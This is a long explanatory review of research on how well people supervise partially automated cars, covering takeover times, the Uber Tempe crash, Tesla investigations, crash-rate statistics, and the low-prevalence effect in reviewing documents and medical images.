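In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants, who all began with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. The standard deviation measures the spread of the averages, so individual drivers varied more than it suggests.

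To find out what lengthens a takeover, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, rather than less | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Second takeover, rather than the first | 1.00 second shorter |
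| A request to take over, rather than none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| A sound, rather than only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The last of these figures comes from at most five experiments. Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people aged about 70.

Drivers take longer to take back control when they have more time available, probably because they check their mirrors and settle into position first. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they are motivated to. The overall average of 2.72 seconds is hard to interpret because it mixes the two.

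Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers in non-emergency conditions. In a simulator, 26 drivers either watched the automation or read a newspaper until the car asked them to resume control. According to *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, a report on the study in the magazine Eureka, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so at a simulated 70 miles an hour. At that speed, the car would travel about 800 metres during the slowest takeover. Drivers who had been reading were slower on average, and their times varied more.

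The drivers had no reason to hurry, so the slowest might have done much better in an emergency. But the range of takeover times matters more than the average when deciding how early a car should ask the driver to take over. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives designers the same advice. The experiment compared two ways of using automation, so it doesn't show how either compares with driving by hand.

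### The return to steady control

A driver who touches the brake after two seconds may still be far from driving normally. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues had drivers use automation on a simulated motorway and analysed results from 37 of them. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. It came back on after a minute of manual driving.

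In both drives, people made few steering corrections for about ten seconds after the automation switched off. They then made a burst of corrections, and their steering settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. The car's position in the lane varied least during the first ten seconds, probably because people had hardly begun to steer. Measurements from those ten seconds alone might therefore have been mistaken for evidence of a very good takeover.

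Steering was better after the regular switch-offs, and Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control more easily when they expect to. However, the other system always switched off when the driver was looking away, so those drivers were distracted as well as surprised, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The experiment also had no fully manual drive, so it shows how long steering took to settle but not how it compared with the steering of someone who had driven all along.

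A quick takeover can be a sign of a bad one. A driver who jerks the wheel one second after an alarm and hits a car in the next lane has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and brakes smoothly. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with little time or a high mental workload reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. They also cite a 2015 review by Radlmayr and Bengler, who found that more warning time led to slower but better takeovers and considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review judged ten seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a figure, because their data are averages and crashes depend on the slowest drivers.

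### Failures that the driver must notice

Without a request to take over, the driver has to notice the problem by watching the road. The saving of 0.58 seconds understates how much a request helps, because it leaves out the people a request would help most.

In a hypothetical experiment, ten drivers get a request to take back control, and all respond in 3 seconds. Another ten get no request, and seven of them respond in 3.5 seconds while three never respond and crash. The average takeover times differ by only half a second, because the three who crashed have no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have left drivers who never responded out of their averages.

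DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations in which an automated system would predictably fail. When the system failed without warning, they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner in these situations than in unpredictable ones. All the drivers were using automation, so the study doesn't compare supervising with driving manually.

### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

If drivers crash because they are looking elsewhere, making them look at the road should prevent those crashes. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) with 106 Volvo employees driving on a test track. In the first of three experiments, the car avoided an obstacle by itself, while the 76 drivers in the other two had to avoid it themselves.

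Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed these 76 drivers' behaviour moment by moment in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Each driver spent half an hour following another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour while the automation drove almost perfectly. The researchers had told them to supervise at all times and warned them that the system might not handle objects in the lane. Sixty had also received classroom training on the system's limitations. Thirty of the 76 had to keep their hands on the wheel, and drivers who looked away too much received reminders.

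The obstacle was either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag. Drivers could first see it from a crest about 11 seconds before reaching it, but then the car in front hid it. That car swerved out of the lane when the obstacle was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The automation did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Only one driver looked away from the road in the last two seconds. About half of those who crashed never started to steer, and none of them braked.

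Keeping hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers required to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but having hands on the wheel did not guarantee a response.

What the drivers expected the car to do seems to have mattered more. Afterwards, they rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. Both groups first looked surprised about seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. In an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, almost all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act.

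These ratings came after the crash or near miss, which may have influenced them. But the explanation makes sense, because the drivers had very little time to find out whether the car would brake. At 70 kilometres an hour, hard braking stops a car in about 27 metres, so a working automatic brake could wait until the car was 1.4 seconds from the obstacle and still stop in time. Every driver who avoided the obstacle had started steering at least a second before reaching it. A driver who waited to be certain that the car wouldn't brake would therefore have had about 0.4 seconds to realise this and start steering, so supervising safely meant acting while the car might still brake by itself.

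Pipkorn and colleagues describe a related result from Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues. When the car in front braked and adaptive cruise control failed without warning, drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. Those with adaptive cruise control apparently let the car in front get closer because they expected their own car to respond.

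In the test-track study, where drivers were looking in the final seconds did not distinguish those who would crash from those who would not. This is strong evidence that a camera watching the driver's eyes is not enough. A longer record of glances might still help to identify drivers at risk, because about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour.

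The study did not test manual driving. All 26 low-trust drivers avoided the obstacle, so it was possible to avoid, but some people driving by hand might also have hit it.

### The same drivers with and without automation

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison between manual and partly automated driving in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. In a simulator, 48 people drove through a town at 30 miles an hour, twice manually and twice with hands-off Level 2 automation. They did one drive of each kind in daylight and the other after dark. About once a minute, they met a pedestrian walking towards the road or an oncoming car about to turn across their path. Half of these pedestrians and cars became real hazards, and the rest stopped in time.

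The researchers told everyone that the automation could not respond to any hazard. Drivers looked at the real hazards equally early in both conditions, but acted sooner when driving by hand. The times below are relative to the moment when the danger became real:

| Hazard | By hand | With automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 seconds before | 0.39 seconds after | 0.97 seconds |
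| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 seconds after | 0.66 seconds after | 0.64 seconds |
| Oncoming car | 1.64 seconds before | 0.59 seconds before | 1.05 seconds |

At this speed, the car travels about 13 metres further for each second the driver's response is delayed. Each person met 24 events, and repetition mostly didn't change how they responded. The same people saw the same kinds of hazard equally early but reacted later when supervising than when driving, which is good evidence that supervising can be harder in at least one respect.

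The drivers had no reason to wait for the automation to brake, so misplaced trust is a less convincing explanation here than on the test track. They may have lost the close link between seeing and steering that manual drivers constantly maintain. But there are simpler explanations. Supervisors had to move their hands and feet to the controls, and the researchers had asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible, which may have made them reluctant to step in. The measurements may also slightly favour manual driving, because any steering movement of more than two degrees counted as a reaction, and people driving by hand turn the wheel anyway.

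The drives lasted only nine minutes each, so they provide little evidence about long exposure. Lee and colleagues cite a longer experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, in which people pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, people with Level 2 automation did not do significantly worse than people driving by hand, but their performance declined more as the drive went on. They became worse at telling hazards from harmless events and gave more false alarms. The experiment supports the view that attention fails over time and, unlike the clock test, compares supervising with driving. The increase in false alarms does not fit the stricter threshold for responding that recent laboratory studies have found.

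The evidence on keeping hands on the wheel is also less settled than the test-track results suggest. Lee and colleagues cite a recent study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers with their hands on the wheel reacted faster when the automation failed without warning. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another experiment in which, among drivers who had ignored reminders, requiring hands on the wheel improved their response when the car drifted out of its lane. Hands on the wheel may help when the car steers wrongly, because the driver can feel the movement and resist it, but the driver can't feel through the wheel that the car is about to miss its chance to avoid an obstacle.

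### How much warning is enough?

Nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis used simulators, and only five used a real car. People who know they can't get hurt may react less urgently, which would make takeovers look too slow. But people in an experiment also expect something to happen, and few of them are exhausted or have used the system for months, which could make takeovers look too fast. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may correctly show which conditions lengthen a takeover even if the times are wrong. Most of the experiments also tested each person more than once. Since people were about a second faster the second time, the averages probably understate how long a first takeover takes.

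In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note that drivers in simulator studies responded later and swerved more aggressively after using automation, with signs that longer use makes both worse. They say it is unknown how far this applies to real driving. The effect of duration is especially important because someone who uses automation on every commute will spend far longer with it than any of these participants did.

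Even an exact average takeover time would not show how much warning to give, because some drivers take much longer than the average. Suppose half of all drivers take over within 2.5 seconds, and the logarithms of their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 (these numbers are also invented). The average is then 2.8 seconds, but one driver in 20 needs more than 5.7 seconds, one in 100 more than 8, and one in 1,000 nearly 12. At 30 metres a second, the car travels about 85 metres during the average takeover and about 350 metres during the slowest in 1,000.

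To find out how much warning drivers need, researchers would have to measure the share who get safely past a hazard at each length of warning, including none. They would test each driver the first time the automation fails after weeks of ordinary use, and count anyone who never responds as having failed. Another group would drive by hand and meet the same hazard with the same time to see it. The warning is long enough if drivers supervising the automation fail no more often than those driving by hand.

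The failures that matter may be rare, which makes them hard to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one driver in 1,000 fails with a given warning, researchers would need to see about 3,000 drivers take over for the first time without a single failure. That is about two-thirds of the number of people in all 129 experiments, and it would cover only one length of warning and one kind of hazard.

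## Should people be asked to supervise cars? The road record

In the simulator study by Lee and colleagues, drivers reacted to hazards up to a second later when they supervised the car than when they drove it. Supervised driving could still be safer overall, because a car that makes few mistakes could prevent more crashes than its supervisor fails to stop. Some engineers would skip partial automation, and others would allow it only with close monitoring of the driver. Tesla argues that its partial automation already makes driving safer.

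### Skip it, monitor it or expand it

In 2012 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, told them to watch the road at all times, and filmed them. One man turned round to search the back seat for his laptop while the car was going 65 miles an hour. John Krafcik, who later ran Google's self-driving company, Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep. Google abandoned the feature and set out to build cars that need no driver.

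In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016), Stephen Casner, Edwin Hutchins and Donald Norman explained why automation is harder to supervise in cars than in airliners. Pilots train extensively with their automation and usually have some time to respond at cruising altitude, while drivers get little or no training and may have a second or two. The three expected the most trouble while cars drive themselves only some of the time, which is a reason to shorten or avoid that period.

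Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer, accepts the same psychology in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* but would keep supervised cars if they help their drivers stay attentive. He doubts that any driver whose car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth. He wants the car to track the driver's eyes, check for signs of distraction such as phone use, drive more cautiously when the driver stops watching, and eventually stop somewhere safe.

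Koopman also wants the car to refuse to drive itself in conditions it was not built for, since a driver can't judge how faded a lane marking can get before the cameras stop detecting it. He argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car always knows they have to brake.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, also wants stricter monitoring. In March 2024 it rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems. It looked for systems that monitor the driver's eyes and hands, escalate their warnings quickly, and slow the car if the driver does not respond. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

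Tesla bases its case on crash rates. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles that customers drove with its Autopilot technology, and one for every 993,000 miles without it. It put the US average at one for every 702,000 miles. If these figures measured the effect of the automation, it would be hard to object even to a very inattentive supervisor.

### Drivers after weeks of use

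The most encouraging study of ordinary drivers is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They recorded Tesla owners driving their own cars, with Autopilot on for 34.8% of the miles. The researchers reviewed 18,928 occasions when Autopilot disengaged and found about 8,700 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash. According to *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on Slashdot, drivers anticipated 90.6% of these situations and reacted in time to another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell under "other", and none involved a slow or missed response.

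These drivers took control in time on thousands of occasions. But the researchers looked only at moments when Autopilot disengaged, so their data would not include cases where a driver missed a hazard but came to no harm and Autopilot stayed on. The takeover experiments that left out drivers who never responded had a similar gap.

The study also covered too few miles to show much about crash risk. Rei gives the total as 323,384 miles, which implies about 112,500 on Autopilot. At the US average that Tesla quotes, people driving that far by hand would have about 0.16 crashes, so drivers supervising Autopilot could crash at several times the average rate and still finish the study without a crash.

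Fridman's team counted a driver's choice of when to use Autopilot as part of "functional vigilance", according to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*. That is reasonable, because choosing well is part of supervising well, but the result then depends on owners who knew when to switch the system off and may not hold for people who use it everywhere. The team did not score the same drivers on tricky situations while driving manually, so the study can't show whether supervising made them better or worse.

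A 2021 MIT study by Alberto Morando and colleagues did compare driving with and without Autopilot, by examining where drivers looked before and after 290 occasions when they switched it off. Drivers looked away from the road more before the switch than after it. This is compatible with Fridman's result, since people may look away when the road seems easy and look back when it doesn't. The risk comes from hazards that appear without warning.

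In IIHS studies, drivers who were new to a partly automated system changed their habits as they used it. In one study, run with MIT, ten volunteers spent four weeks driving a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, as they were at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with it on as when driving manually.

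In another IIHS study, published in 2024, 14 people borrowed Teslas for a month. In just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within seconds by nudging the wheel, and over the weeks they took their hands off again sooner after each warning. They had learned how to satisfy the monitor, which is different from learning to watch the road. But around half of the warnings came when drivers had a hand on the wheel and weren't moving it enough for the car to detect.

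All these studies are small, and none measured crashes. They are good evidence that people look away more when the car is driving and that the habit grows with use, but weaker evidence that this is dangerous.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car could drive itself along a mapped route, but Uber required a paid operator to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, had data from the car and video of the operator. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

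| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classifies her variously as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an imminent collision and starts a one-second delay before any braking | Still looking down |
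| About 1 | Still in the delay | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Self-driving mode ends | Starts to steer |

The car was doing 39 miles an hour when it hit the pedestrian. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she was crossing until she was in the car's path. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake hard unnecessarily. In signal detection terms, Uber set a strict threshold for the machine and relied on the operator to catch what it missed. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

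While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest glance, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap, lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no such activity, and phone records showed a television programme streaming throughout the trip.

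The operator started streaming before the car reached public roads, so the vigilance decrement can't be the main explanation for her distraction. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and probably expected nothing to happen. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Watching the road was her job, and she might have only seconds to prevent a death, so even by Moray and Inagaki's standard she should have looked more often.

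The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The two seconds are counted from when the car came out of a bend, and the four from when its radar first detected the pedestrian. But the estimate is for someone driving, and someone supervising may need longer. If the operator had reacted a second later than a manual driver, as some people did in the simulator, she would have had one second instead of two. She might also have waited to see whether the car would brake, as drivers who trusted the automation on Volvo's test track seem to have done. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but with less time to spare than the estimate suggests.

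Uber's own decisions had removed other protection:

- When this operator began training, each car carried two people. One watched the road and the other recorded events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), companies such as GM's Cruise used two.
- Uber's system disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 miles an hour in the other three.
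- Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency had contributed. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. When Uber resumed testing, it made changes that did not depend on finding more conscientious operators: it put a second person back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left the Volvo's own braking system on.

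### Tesla's recall and the visibility investigation

In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, began investigating Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while Autopilot was on. When it closed the case in April 2024, it reported 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. Most drivers who are watching the road can brake or steer within five seconds, so the drivers in these crashes were probably not paying attention or expected the car to act.

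By then Tesla had recalled 2,031,220 vehicles. Digital Trends reports that the December 2023 recall concerned controls that did not do enough to prevent misuse, though Tesla disputed NHTSA's analysis. A software update made the visual alerts more prominent and let the car suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Nearly every car received the update, but that does not show that it worked. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, citing crashes in updated cars and its own tests.

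A larger investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable Level 2 system that also handles city streets. In March 2026, NHTSA began an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles, an estimate given in its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* notes that the agency may still find no defect.

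This investigation is about the system's warnings more than the driver's attention. FSD relies entirely on cameras, which work poorly in glare, fog or dust. The system allegedly doesn't detect when its view has deteriorated, and so doesn't warn the driver properly. In a notice with the same title that closed the earlier stage of the inquiry, NHTSA describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla judged that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify.

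NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, adds that the drivers may not have known that the cameras were working poorly, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Norman made a similar complaint about an autopilot that doesn't show when it is having difficulty. A driver can see the fog but can't easily tell how much fog the software can handle. Better eye tracking would do little for a driver who is watching the road and believes the cameras are working well.

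### What drivers say afterwards

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on, and his statement was the main evidence for it. If he is right, both the car's hazard detection and its driver monitoring failed, but otherwise the crash may have nothing to do with supervision.

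On 19 June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) also reports that he said the self-driving software was on. There was good reason to wait for the car's data before accepting his account.

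He was right that FSD was engaged. But according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was going more than 70 miles an hour where the limit was 30. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

In the Katy crash, the supervisor appears to have overridden FSD and made the car go faster than the system would have, rather than missed a mistake by the system. The case also shows how hard crashes are to classify, since it would be included in a count of crashes with FSD engaged but probably not in a count of crashes that FSD caused. A fair measure of supervised driving has to include the errors that supervisors introduce.

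### Can a camera keep drivers attentive?

Tesla has used a cabin camera as its main driver monitor since 2024. According to its owner's manual, the monitoring does not work if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes owners who defeat the monitoring with doll heads or photographs of themselves.

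NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners who were asleep or otherwise distracted, 17 of them from 2026. One owner said he slept while the system drove, and that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". Koopman would expect people to respond this way as automation improves. The videos show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often, because people post unusual clips and nobody knows how many hours of attentive driving there were for each one.

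US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi has asked regulators whether the camera still works when a driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. He also objected to a message encouraging drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". A tired driver might be safer with FSD than without it, and safer still after a rest. A message that recommends FSD could persuade someone to keep driving when they should stop.

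Stricter monitoring would probably stop some people from sleeping or watching television. It is less likely to help people who look at the road but expect the car to deal with what they see, like the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track. Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025) note that fatal collisions have involved Ford's BlueCruise as well as Autopilot, and BlueCruise has a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

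Monitoring may even reassure people. In a 2022 IIHS survey, 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, which also tracks the driver's gaze, said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The figure was 42% for Autopilot and 12% for a Nissan system that requires hands on the wheel. The three groups bought different cars and saw different advertising, so the monitoring may not explain the difference.

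European regulators check a supervised system before drivers can use it. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD under UN Regulation 171, which requires such systems to monitor the driver and escalate their warnings. According to Popa, the review took 18 months and covered more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they switch FSD on. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. Digital Trends expects an EU-wide vote in December 2026 at the earliest.

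Outsiders can't judge the Dutch assessment, because it is confidential at Tesla's request. The test distance, about a million miles, is also too short to reveal much about crash rates, because US drivers would have only one or two crashes over that distance on average.

### Why the published crash rates don't settle it

Tesla's figures compare different kinds of driving. People have used Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people driving by hand have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, and that automation changes neither rate. If 90% of automated miles are on motorways but only 30% of manual ones, the automated miles will have 0.65 crashes per million and the manual miles 1.55. Automation would look more than twice as safe, though it prevented no crashes. Even if it raised both rates by 20%, it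 would still look about twice as safe.

Road type probably doesn't explain the whole gap in Tesla's figures, but the figures have other problems. When drivers switch the automation off because the road is getting difficult, as Fridman's drivers did thousands of times, the hardest moments count as manual driving. Tesla partly corrects for this by counting a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds before the impact. The comparison with the US average is worse, because Tesla counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure includes many milder ones. Teslas are also newer than the average car and have automatic emergency braking whether or not Autopilot is on.

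IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, tried to isolate the effect of partial automation by comparing similar cars with different equipment. In 2024 they reported on Nissan and BMW models, using insurance claims and police records. Emergency braking clearly reduced crashes, but they found no convincing evidence that partial automation reduced them further. Nissans with partial automation had fewer crashes of some kinds, but this was also true on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use it, so something else about those cars or their owners was probably responsible.

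This is better evidence than Tesla's, because it compares whole cars instead of selected miles. But the researchers could not tell whether the automation was on at the time of a crash, and crashes elsewhere could hide a modest benefit on motorways. These systems are also much less capable than current FSD. The study is a good reason not to assume a benefit, but it doesn't rule one out.

In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for its cars' monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by driving mode, including FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. These totals would help outsiders check Tesla's rates. But NHTSA asks for road type only for each crash, not for mileage, so the answers would not remove the main bias.

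A randomised trial would show whether giving people FSD changes how often they crash. Tesla sells FSD by monthly subscription, so it could give a random half of a large group of non-subscribers a free year and offer the others nothing. Researchers would compare all crashes per mile in the two groups, whoever was driving at the time. The comparison would therefore not depend on which roads people chose for FSD, when they switched it off, or whether a crash like the one in Katy counts as the software's fault. Emergency braking would stay on in every car. The trial should last many months, since people grow less attentive with use.

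If these drivers would normally have one serious crash per million miles and drive 12,000 miles a year, a trial would need about 58,000 cars for a year, with about 630 crashes in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in crashes. If people used FSD for only a third of their miles, a 20% reduction during those miles would lower their overall crash rate by only about 7%, and the trial would need about 570,000 cars. Tesla has several times that many on the road. Fatal crashes are roughly a hundred times rarer, so a trial that counted only deaths would be impractical.

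Researchers could test the case for monitoring by randomly assigning the drivers with FSD to either ordinary or much stricter monitoring. If both groups had fewer crashes than the drivers without FSD, Tesla would be right. If only the strictly monitored group did, Koopman and IIHS would be right. If neither did, there would be little reason to ask people to supervise cars, at least with the software in the trial.

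## Does having enough time solve the problem? Spelling checkers, translations and mammograms

On Volvo's test track, drivers had about three seconds to avoid an obstacle after the car in front swerved away. An editor can reread a text and may find a mistake missed the first time. The editor can also compare the text with the original, look something up and undo a bad change. If people supervise cars badly mainly because they have too little time, they should be much better at checking documents.

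Bainbridge ended "Ironies of Automation" by saying that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, writes that office work with AI rarely involves the emergencies of an industrial plant, where an operator may have seconds to act.

| | Supervising a car | Editing a text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Often a few seconds | Minutes to days |
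| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after a crash | Easy until someone sends the text or acts on it |
| Evidence | On the road, changing, and partly out of sight | The wording is on the page, but the facts behind it may not be |
| Who sets the pace | The car and the traffic | The editor, unless there is a deadline |
| Cost of a miss | Possibly a death, within seconds | Anything from a misspelt name to a wrong dose, often discovered later |

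Friedrichsen doubts that checkers will set the pace. A company that buys AI to work faster than people also needs someone to understand the output faster than people normally can. Suppose a machine drafts 100 pages a day and a careful check takes ten minutes a page. One person would need almost 17 hours to check a day's work, so they would have to skim unless the machine produced fewer pages.

Lapses of attention should matter less when a reviewer has enough time. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Losing track of the situation should also matter less, since a reviewer can spend 20 minutes working out what is happening.

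The other difficulties should remain. A reviewer whose German is rusty may never notice that a fluent English translation has dropped a "not", however long they look at it. This is a silent defect, an error that no failed test, alarm or visible fault reveals. Norman's complaint about machines that don't report their problems therefore also applies to documents. Even a reviewer with plenty of time may reasonably check a translation less carefully if the machine is reliable.

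### Missing rare targets without any hurry

Having enough time does not prevent the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a little like baggage screeners looking for weapons. People could take as long as they liked over each image. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. They also said "no" faster when tools were rare. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people give up each search sooner after many correct "no" answers.

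Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session and missed a much smaller share of the cancers than radiologists had missed in the clinic. Part of the difference may be that people try harder in a test.

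Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), tested whether being able to undo an answer helps. Twenty people searched 1,400 images for tools, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. These are the shares of tools they missed:

| Images containing a tool | Could not undo | Could undo |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
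| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People with the undo key at first missed 27% of the rarest tools, almost as many as people without it did, but then corrected most of these misses. They had apparently seen the tool but answered "no" too quickly. This is some of the best evidence that untimed checking is safer than supervising a car, because a driver can't go back and undo a mistake.

But it may not apply to harder work. People in this experiment took less than three seconds per image on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubt that radiologists miss things because they answer too hastily. Van Wert and colleagues later used realistic X-ray images of luggage and found that letting people undo an answer did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

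Making people slow down seems to help surprisingly little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing slower answers. Only mixing in bursts in which targets were frequent and people got feedback raised detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people who have to slow down may simply start searching later.

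People may also miss rare errors because they are thinking about something else. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people's searches for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked people whether they had been thinking about the task. When their minds wandered, people missed more targets and took slightly longer to decide correctly that there was no target. A reviewer who spends longer on a page has therefore not necessarily given it more attention. Mind wandering explained much of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, though Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably has some direct effect as well. Their experiment didn't control when people's minds wandered, so it can't prove that wandering caused the misses.

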